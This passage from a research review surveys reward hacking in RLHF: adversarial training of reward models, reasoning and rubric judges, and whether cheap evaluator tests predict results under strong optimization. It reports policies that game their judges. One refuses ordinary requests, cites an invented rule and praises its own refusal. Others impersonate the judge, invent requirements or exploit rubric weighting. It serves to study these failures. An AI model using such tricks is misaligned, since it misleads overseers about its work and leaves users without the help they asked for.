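| Reward model retrained on Beigi and colleagues' attacks | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Frozen reward model with an auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The repaired model did only slightly better than a plain ensemble. Beigi and colleagues blame biases that R2 can't expose because both reward models learned them from the same data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit themselves.

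The auditor in the last row is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal features. It is trained against an attacker that tries to score highly without being caught. During policy training, the auditor estimates how likely each response is to be genuine, and a low estimate scales down the reward. The auditor probably does better than a retrained reward model because it uses information the score leaves out. On genuine and exploitative responses with nearly equal scores (0.91 and 0.89), its average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. Beigi and colleagues argue instead that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix while the auditor acts throughout training, but they freeze the auditor before policy training starts, so it is a one-time fix too. The comparison comes from the developers of the winning method, and nobody else seems to have repeated it.

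### Other ways to recognize a wrong score

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) labels each response as good or bad according to which policy wrote it. Its method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to write good responses. At each word, it lists the policy's most likely continuations and picks one that the reward model scores low, with some weight on fluency. The result should be a good response with an undeservedly low score. To get bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and steers it towards high scores. It keeps only the responses that reverse the ranking of an original pair, then retrains the reward model with them. To save effort, it does this for only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential.

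A good policy sometimes writes a bad response, and steering towards low scores will tend to select those cases, which weakens the assumption that the policy's responses are good. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could check the examples in practice.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses edits that cannot improve a text, such as scrambling letters or inserting an unrelated sentence. If the score rises after such an edit, the evaluator has made an error, and training penalizes the rise. The paper combines training on scrambled text, word swaps guided by the model's gradients, inserted sentences, and small shifts in the numbers that represent each word. This approach gives the most reliable labels of any of these methods, but it covers only errors that somebody can produce by spoiling a text.

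The pessimistic reward model of Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, involves no judgement about individual outputs. At every update, a policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the current reward model picks its favourite. Training then minimizes

(average score of the favourites − average score of a reference policy's responses) + β × (loss on the preference data)

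Training the evaluator against deliberate attacks closely resembles training an energy function, which also lowers the score of whatever its own sampler finds. Unlike an energy function, the evaluator also has a preference loss, which helps keep scores high where people's choices support them. Where the data contain no evidence either way, a response's score falls even if the response is excellent.

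### Conservative models in design optimization

Engineers face the same problem when they have measurements of past designs and cannot test new ones. They can train a network to predict a design's value, then change the design step by step in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. This often produces an invalid design with a very high predicted value.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build the attack into the training loss:

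½ × average of (f(x) − y)² over the data + α × (average of f over attacked designs − average of f over the data)

Here y is the measured value of design x. An attacked design is made by starting from a design in the data and taking T = 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current f. The squared error keeps predictions accurate on known designs. The α term lowers predictions for designs that the ascent finds and raises them for known designs, so that the network does not predict low values everywhere. Attacked designs have no measurements, so without a further constraint their predictions could fall too far. Training therefore adjusts α with the aim that, for designs described by continuous numbers, 50 steps of ascent raise the predicted value by at most half a standard deviation on average.

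Under assumptions about the smoothness of the functions and the behaviour of the network, a large enough α guarantees that the average prediction for designs found by T steps of search is no higher than their average true value. The guarantee doesn't cover longer searches, so Trabucco and colleagues use 50 steps both in training and when they look for a new design. Short-run samplers are likewise run for the same number of steps in use as in training.

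In tests with more search steps, the true value of the designs found with an ordinary network was good at a well-chosen number of steps but soon fell. With the conservative network, it stayed high as the search went on. Loosening the limit on the predicted rise made the search more stable, which casts doubt on the obvious explanation that the limit makes the slopes gentle, so that extra steps change little.

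Each method proposed 128 designs per task. The conservative network was the only method whose best proposal beat the best known design on all seven tasks. Finding the best of 128 requires real tests, however, so the median design is a better measure of what the evaluator achieves alone. The table gives the median design's normalized true value on five tasks.

| Task | Best design in the data | Ordinary network | Conservative network |
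|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Body of a four-legged robot | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Superconducting material | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| DNA sequence that binds a protein | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

On the robot tasks, the ordinary network's designs were far worse than the best known design. Conservative training prevented nearly all of this shortfall for the two robot bodies, but only about a third of it for the controller. On the other two tasks, the ordinary network worked well, and conservative training lost much or all of that network's improvement. The median design from conservative training was clearly better than the best known design only on the DNA task.

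### Attackers stronger than the one in training

Tamber and colleagues measured the effect of search strength on a retriever, a model that scores passages for a search engine. They trained it against single scrambling edits, then attacked it with long sequences of such edits. The stronger search scored up to 16 times as many candidates as the weaker one.

| Retriever | Successful attacks, weaker search | Successful attacks, stronger search |
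|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 99.7% |
| Trained against scrambling | 9% | 78% |

Anyone who ran only the weaker search would conclude that training had nearly solved the problem. The training still helped, since attacking the trained retriever took about four times as many edits.

Robustness to one kind of attack carries over only partly to others. The next table gives success rates against 3-billion-parameter reward models under the stronger search. Each of the first three attacks succeeds if the edited version of a rejected response outscores the preferred one. An inserted sentence succeeds if it raises the score of a good response by any amount.

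| Trained against | Scrambling | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-looking swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Scrambling | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| All four kinds of training | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

Another language model suggests words that fit the context for the natural-looking swaps. None of the training included these swaps, and they still succeeded almost every time, but the combined training raised the average number of edits needed from 49 to 83.

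Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped working after two rounds, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attack succeeds only where R1 and R2 disagree. If both share the remaining errors, the attack fails no matter how many errors are left.

The pessimistic reward model gives the best evidence of robustness to a stronger optimizer. Xu and colleagues trained it against best-of-64, which moves a policy by at most 3.2 nats, and then used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. A language-model judge compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people.

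| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

Without a KL penalty, the policy moved 114 nats from its start and still wrote good summaries, while the policy trained against the ordinary reward model collapsed. This shows that an evaluator can withstand a kind of optimizer that was not used in its training. The improvement over limiting the optimizer was small, though, since the ordinary reward model did almost as well with a KL penalty. The result also comes from models with only 1 billion parameters.

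Under best-of-n, the pessimistic model's lead over the ordinary model shrank from 9.8 points with 16 draws to 2.6 points with 128, even though Xu and colleagues retrained the pessimistic model for each n. The ordinary model was still improving at 128 draws, so the search was too weak to show whether pessimism prevents a decline.

Evidence for the other methods is thinner. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on their combined reward model and on an ordinary one. A judge preferred the policies trained on the combined model in about 46% of comparisons and the others in 40% to 43%, with the rest tied. Pathmanathan and Huang's reward model was on average more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters. They tested it with best-of-16 and with reinforcement learning that they stopped early, neither of which is a strong test.

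### Accuracy on ordinary outputs and the cost of an attacker

The measured effects of adversarial training on reward models' accuracy on ordinary inputs are small, with some gains and some losses. A loss would not be surprising, because adversarial training often lowers image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | 83.3% | 84.0% |
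| Pathmanathan and Huang, helpfulness and harmlessness data | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Pathmanathan and Huang, safety data | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Tamber and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Tamber and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 66.9% | 67.8% |

Pathmanathan and Huang used 512 test pairs per data set, which gives each figure a standard error of about two points, so neither of the declines they report is clearly real. However, Bukharin and colleagues got the best policies with about 1,000 attack pairs and worse ones with more, perhaps because the attacks resemble each other and the reward model overfits to them. Xu and colleagues judge their model by the policies it produces, so their results don't show how much pessimism reduces its ordinary accuracy.

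Training the attacker can take a lot of compute. Bukharin and colleagues used 224 GPU-hours to train an ordinary reward model and a policy, and adding two rounds of attack and repair raised the total to 672. Each round takes as much compute as the whole ordinary process, because training the attacker takes as long as training the policy. Tamber and colleagues' single edits take much less compute to produce. Their combined training of a 3-billion-parameter reward model took about 36 GPU-hours, but they give no figure for ordinary training to compare it with. No one seems to have measured how the compute needed for a given level of robustness grows as the attacker gets stronger.

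Developers who can reliably measure quality may have little reason to triple the computation, since they could stop an ordinary run near its peak, and the repaired reward model barely raised that peak. Other developers would benefit from a longer safe stretch of training, but they would still have no direct way to tell when it had ended.

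## The case for larger evaluators that reason before they score

Adversarial training corrects the errors that an attacker happens to find. A more capable evaluator should have fewer errors to begin with, and Gao and colleagues' larger reward models held up better under optimization. Recent work on more capable evaluators often also has them write out their reasoning before scoring, so that they can check an output step by step when they might otherwise react mainly to how it looks.

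*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a mistake that reasoning should catch. A small policy had to work out how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31. A judge with 7 billion parameters, which could answer only "Yes" or "No", accepted the solution. A judge that redid the last sum would have got 41 and rejected it.

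Suppose a better evaluator in the earlier worked example overrates one output in a million instead of one in 100,000. With 60,000 draws per prompt, the flawed output wins about 6% of the time instead of 45%. In reinforcement learning with a penalty of b = 1, it makes up 2% of the ideal policy's outputs instead of 18%. But if developers halve the penalty, its share rises to 99.8%. So a more capable evaluator can withstand more optimization, but it still eventually fails if the policy can reach any large errors that remain.

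### Reasoning judges and judges that answer at once

Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't, using both in reinforcement learning. Their gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9 to about 164,000 responses from a pool of other language models. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to reproduce the gold evaluator's written reasoning along with its scores, a step called distillation. They then went through a round of reinforcement learning, which mainly fixed badly formatted answers.

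Three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters were then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. All the policies trained against non-reasoning judges severely overoptimized, and most ended with the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. A larger judge generally delayed the fall in gold score and raised its peak, but policies still overoptimized against the 14-billion-parameter judge, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

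The smallest reasoning judge failed in the same way, though less badly. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising as training went on. On ordinary responses, the 4-billion reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator slightly less than the 14-billion non-reasoning judge did (0.86 versus 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), so better prediction of gold scores on those responses doesn't explain the rise.

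### Outputs that fooled the gold evaluator

The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. Given a request for an essay on personal habits, it refused, cited an invented rule against such requests, and added text declaring the refusal correct. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 or so outputs they inspected. The gold evaluator treated the invented rule as real and gave top marks. Its instructions already included warnings against manipulative outputs, and adding warnings about this specific pattern did not help.

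Both evaluators rated the policy as nearly perfect, but its users would have received nothing they wanted. Someone who looked only at the gold score would have taken this experiment as the best evidence yet that reasoning judges prevent overoptimization.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in the experiment. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. It scored 39% on the benchmark's harder general prompts. The other two policies did not do as well.

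Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. Among other tricks, it invented extra requirements and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which counted against the other response.

A rising gold score therefore needs to be checked by people who read the outputs or against answers that a program can verify. Asking another strong model may not be enough. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, collected ten responses from late in a policy's training that human annotators had labelled harmful but a commercial safety judge had confidently passed. Each of the language-model judges they tried, including frontier models, caught at most one. Ten cases are few, but they came from an optimized policy, where a gold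 evaluator's accuracy matters most.

### Distillation, rubrics and reasoning effort

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time to find out why the reasoning judges did so well on the gold score. The table compares the resulting judges.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold evaluator | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, distilled, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |
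| 8 billion, distilled, about 200 tokens | 0.86 | Lower on average than with 980 tokens |
| 8 billion, distilled, about 43 tokens | 0.80 | More severe overoptimization |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |

The gold evaluator wrote a separate rubric for each prompt. With these rubrics, the 14-billion-parameter judge had the highest agreement in the table, but policies still exploited it. Longer reasoning helped only judges that had learned to reason from the gold evaluator.

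Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs supervision of its reasoning as well as its verdicts. A less encouraging explanation is that a distilled judge copies the gold evaluator's way of reasoning, probably including its weaknesses, so a trick that fools the judge is likely to fool the gold evaluator too. A judge trained without distillation has more weaknesses that the gold evaluator doesn't share, so policies that exploit them get lower gold scores. If this is right, the table measures how closely each judge's errors resemble the gold evaluator's, not how well it resists exploitation. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the gold evaluator both supplied the reasoning and scored the results. But copying cannot be the full explanation, because the strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, which supplied none of the reasoning.

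*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* appears to contradict the case for reasoning. It used Qwen3 judges, which chose the better of two drafts, to train policies to write stories. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size. But judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons, and those policies' scores fell less from their peak by the end of training.

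The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges in the story experiment were trained only with reinforcement learning, and judges trained that way failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment too. The story experiment's gold evaluator answered without reasoning. So in both studies, the most successful judges had learned to produce the same kind of output as the gold evaluator, as the copying explanation would predict.

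The story experiment's gold scores also call for caution. When a different judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only side's story in 42, which is close to chance. In one of the matched comparisons, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. A judge comparing two stories at a time can easily miss such repetition, as with the word "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' stories.

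### Judge capability and the gap between judge and policy

Developers keep replacing policies with more capable ones, so it matters whether exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. If it depends on the lead, judges have to improve as fast as policies. Wang tested this by training policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 combinations. Wang gave the judges each solution but not the correct answer, and required a "Yes" or "No" without reasoning.

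Wang measures the depth of exploitation by the fooled fraction, which is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the share it rejected at first. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, the fooled fraction is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table gives the results for the three main Qwen judges.

| Judge (parameters) | Policy (parameters) | Steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Fooled fraction in steps 101–150 |
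|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 21 | 0.97 |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 26 | 0.82 |
| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 37 | 0.65 |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | Not reached in three of four runs | 0.37 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 90 | 0.41 |

Tripling the size of the policy made little difference compared with changing the judge. Before the runs, Wang chose two judge-policy pairs to test whether a judge's size relative to the policy determined how quickly it was fooled. The 3-billion-parameter judge is about six times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge is about five times the size of the larger one. If relative size were the deciding factor, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion judge, but it reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner.

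Across all 12 combinations, the final fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 with the judge's initial skill at telling right answers from wrong ones and at −0.30 with its lead over the policy. With so few combinations, Wang could not show that the difference between the two correlations was more than chance. Parameter count also predicted the fooled fraction poorly across model families. Against the smaller policy, the fraction was 0.37 for the 7-billion Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8-billion Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7-billion OLMo judge.

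None of the policies became noticeably better at mathematics. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead of using the judges, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the judges were at least part of the problem. The smaller policy made no clear progress even when rewarded for correct answers.

Evidence from larger policies is mixed. In the story experiment, a 14-billion-parameter judge trained a 4-billion-parameter policy better than smaller judges did, so extra capacity still helped once the judge was larger than the policy. But with a fixed 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score peaked at about step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, at about step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of training for smaller policies. The larger policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, although each setting had only one run.

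Improving a judge on ordinary answers can make it easier to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a version fine-tuned to check mathematics. The fine-tuned version was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The fine-tuned version also accepted a worthless answer, a single opening brace, as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

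The researchers had planted such answers in the policy's training data because it rarely produced them on its own. The smallest judge they tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, almost never accepted the planted answers, and no policy exploited it. That judge specializes in comparing an answer with a known solution, which is a much narrower task than judging an essay.

### A reasoning judge weaker than its policy

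In Wang's experiments, the only judge smaller than its policy could solve the problems about as well as the policy could, so those runs provide little evidence about supervision by a weaker model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a weaker judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reasoned before giving its verdict. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

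The reward then kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. The policy had begun to add commentary that impersonated the judge. This commentary appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A judge that is allowed to reason may therefore stop checking carefully once a policy has learned to influence it.

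The judge's capability still mattered. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to 50 words, the policy exploited it faster.

### Stronger judges applying a rubric

Many developers have the judge apply a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Three frontier models graded the same responses. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted how many of the rubric points that the training judge had newly begun to credit were ones that all three frontier models rejected.

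| Training judge | Newly credited points rejected, medicine | Newly credited points rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

This is good evidence that a stronger judge helps. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. With the weak judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved almost exactly like the 7-billion one, which fits Wang's finding that the judge matters more than the policy. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as giving a response credit for a point with two requirements when it met only one.

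A judge can also apply a poor rubric correctly. One policy was trained on medical questions with the strong judge. When given the rubric, the three frontier models preferred this policy to its starting version on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting version on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Even so, the strong judge cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in both subjects.

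A strong optimizer can also exploit the way a rubric adds up its points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that in a weighted sum, a response can miss a critical point and make up the loss on easier ones. Suppose that telling a patient with chest pain to seek emergency care is worth four points and six minor details are worth one each. An answer that gives the warning and one detail scores 5 out of 10, while one that gives all six details without the warning scores 6. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because these are the correct scores under the rubric. The paper describes an alternative that gives credit for a group of points only if the response meets all of them.

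### Judges that answer first and judges with a critic

Supporters of reasoning judges can reply that these judges were reasoning about the wrong thing. A judge that starts from the policy's answer may only explain why that answer looks right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) supports this. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own verdicts about school mathematics until it passed 94% of its answers, although only 20% were correct. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. Even when told to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure, the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a smaller test set.

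Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer the whole time. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit was about 7%.

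The protection also held during training. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the reward depended on whether their answers matched, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy did not improve, but the reward no longer overstated it.

This method requires a judge that can do the task. Zhou also had judges choose the best of 16 programs. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the share of chosen programs that the judge passed was 38 percentage points higher than the share that worked. When the judge wrote its own solution first, this gap fell to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. A judge that must solve the problem first therefore helps least when the policy is much more capable than the judge.

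Kenton and colleagues added a critic to help the weaker judge. The critic argued that the policy's solution was wrong and earned more reward when the judge agreed. The same model was trained as both policy and critic. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy kept its peak accuracy, but that peak rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on known answers. A critic can also exploit a judge. Without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solutions it was attacking.

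These results support a narrower version of the original case. Within a model family, a more capable judge generally withstands more optimization, and judges that commit to their own answers can prevent most false acceptances on problems they can solve. Both the independent-answer method and the critic were tested on tasks with checkable answers. Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended work could commit to a rubric before reading the response, but has not tested this. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that much would then depend on the rubric. For essays and stories, someone still has to read the outputs after long optimization, because neither scale nor reasoning has yet made a judge's scores trustworthy on their own.

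## Whether tests under weak optimizers predict results under strong ones

Developers usually have to choose an evaluator before they can see how it behaves in a long training run. They measure each candidate's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, or try it in best-of-n with a few draws, and expect the one that does best to keep working under reinforcement learning. If they are right, they can keep training evaluators on ordinary outputs and choose among them with these tests, which take little compute. Otherwise, they have to run the strong optimizer against every candidate, and they have a much stronger reason to use it in training the evaluator too, through retraining or deliberate attacks.

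According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), judging a reward model by the policy it trains is expensive and noisy, and the result also depends on the algorithm, the policy network and the amount of computation. These problems make cheaper tests attractive.

The experiments described so far give mixed evidence. Gao and colleagues correctly forecast quality at 60,000 draws from results at 1,000, but only within best-of-n sampling. Some of the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed almost equally well with the gold evaluator on ordinary responses, yet training against them produced very different policies.

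### RewardBench 2 and 17 training runs

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. On most prompts, the model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The first comparison was between the test and best-of-16 selection. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3, on seven other benchmarks. Their test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark results of the responses they chose, so the low-compute test works well for this use.

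They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models and measured the best checkpoint of each run on nine benchmarks. The starting policy averaged 54.1. (The two sets of benchmarks differ, so the last two columns of the table are not comparable with each other.)

| Reward models | Test score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
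| Three deliberately bad ones, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu 3, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest test score, 72.9, was also the best in best-of-16, but PPO against it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Another model scored 49.8 and had the worst best-of-16 result outside the deliberately bad group, yet PPO against it raised the average by 6.1 points. The two models trained on different prompts also lagged in PPO, though they had not done especially well in best-of-16.

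Over all 17 reward models, the best-of-16 and PPO results have a correlation of about 0.85, but almost all of it comes from the three bad models. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.5. Among the nine well-matched models it is close to zero, because PPO worked about equally well with all of them. The best-of-16 tests therefore identified the reward models that nobody should use, but were little help in predicting how the others would perform under PPO.

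Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Even a fairly small mismatch seems to matter, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained network and differ only in later training. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, and three other reward model benchmarks showed the same pattern. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

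Still, only five models were mismatched, and three of those share the same base. Because the researchers kept the best checkpoint of each run, the table shows the highest score a policy reached with each reward model, not whether that score lasted under further optimization. A reward model whose policy peaks at 60 and then collapses gets the same result as one whose policy stays at 60.

### Accuracy and the gain it predicts

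Under the simplest assumptions, accuracy would tell developers everything they need. Suppose that quality and the evaluator's noise are independent and normally distributed. As before, the real gain is then a fixed share of the gain in score, and accuracy on random pairs determines that share:

real share = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

An evaluator that ranks 75% of pairs correctly delivers 50% of its apparent gain, one that ranks 80% correctly delivers 65%, and one that ranks 90% correctly delivers 90%.

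Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared this relationship with real reward models. They trained ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different fraction of the training labels for each. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold evaluator for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold evaluator and proxy. For each pair, they measured how much of the available gain the proxy delivered:

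(gold gain from optimizing the proxy) / (gold gain from optimizing the gold evaluator itself)

Accuracy on a standard test set had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy put the pairs in the right order. Accuracy was a weaker predictor for the stronger optimizer, but still a useful one. In some cases, though, proxies of similar accuracy behaved quite differently. With one gold evaluator, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n searched harder, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, which independent noise can't cause.

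The best test also depended on the optimizer. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when it compared very good responses with middling ones. This is presumably because PPO moves the policy further up the quality range, where the evaluator has to tell good responses apart. This suggests that tests could easily be improved by using responses as good as those the policy is expected to produce. Taking the test responses from the policy itself raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.61 to 0.65 and lowered the one for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64.

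These numbers probably make accuracy look like a better predictor than it is, because the ten reward models differed mainly in how much random label noise they were trained on, which is exactly what accuracy measures. Reward models with different base models, training data or biases can fail in ways that random label flips don't reproduce.

### A perfect ranking that trains slowly

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so an evaluator that ranks every pair correctly is optimal for it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such an evaluator need not be best for reinforcement learning, where the size of each update depends on how far apart the scores are. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy hardly changes, even if the ranking is correct.

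An example with two reward models shows the difference. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | Share of the policy's responses | True quality | Score from the exact model | Score from the rough model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Partly correct | 40% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 40% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| Gibberish | almost none | −1 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The exact model ranks all six pairs correctly. The rough model gets one pair the wrong way round, because it prefers wrong responses to partly correct ones. In best-of-4, the exact model does better, with an average true quality of 0.67 against 0.60. (A single draw averages 0.28.)

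If the policy is trained by reinforcement learning with one adjustable number per response, each update changes a response's number in proportion to the response's probability times the gap between its score and the policy's average score. For the correct response, the gap is 1 − 0.976 = 0.024 under the exact model and 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 under the rough one. When the effects on all responses are added up, true quality at first rises about 18 times as fast with the rough model. The exact model uses nearly its whole scale to separate gibberish from everything else, and this policy almost never writes gibberish. A policy that often did would improve quickly with the exact model. Razin and colleagues also proved in general that the best reward model depends on the policy.

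Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement. The limit grows in proportion to

1 / (variance of the scores)^(1/3)

so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the limit ten times higher.

Researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several proxy evaluators, with another reward model as the gold evaluator. One proxy was the gold evaluator with its scores compressed, which kept the ranking perfect but cut the variance to 0.111. It improved the policy much more slowly than proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the compressed proxy, which the researchers had designed to be accurate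 but slow to improve the policy. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.94.

This result concerns speed more than robustness. In longer runs, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the gold evaluator, and sometimes fell. A developer who selected for variance alone could choose an evaluator that quickly moves the policy in the wrong direction. This happened with one public reward model, which had the highest variance for every policy but poor accuracy. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, also divide each prompt's scores by their spread, which would remove most of the difference in the example above.

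Low variance in their scores might explain the results of the Llama-based reward models in the PPO experiment. If a reward model ranked Tulu 3's responses well but gave them nearly equal scores, it would excel in best-of-16, but PPO would improve the policy slowly. Measuring the spread of the models' scores on those responses would be an easy check.

### Which ranking errors do harm

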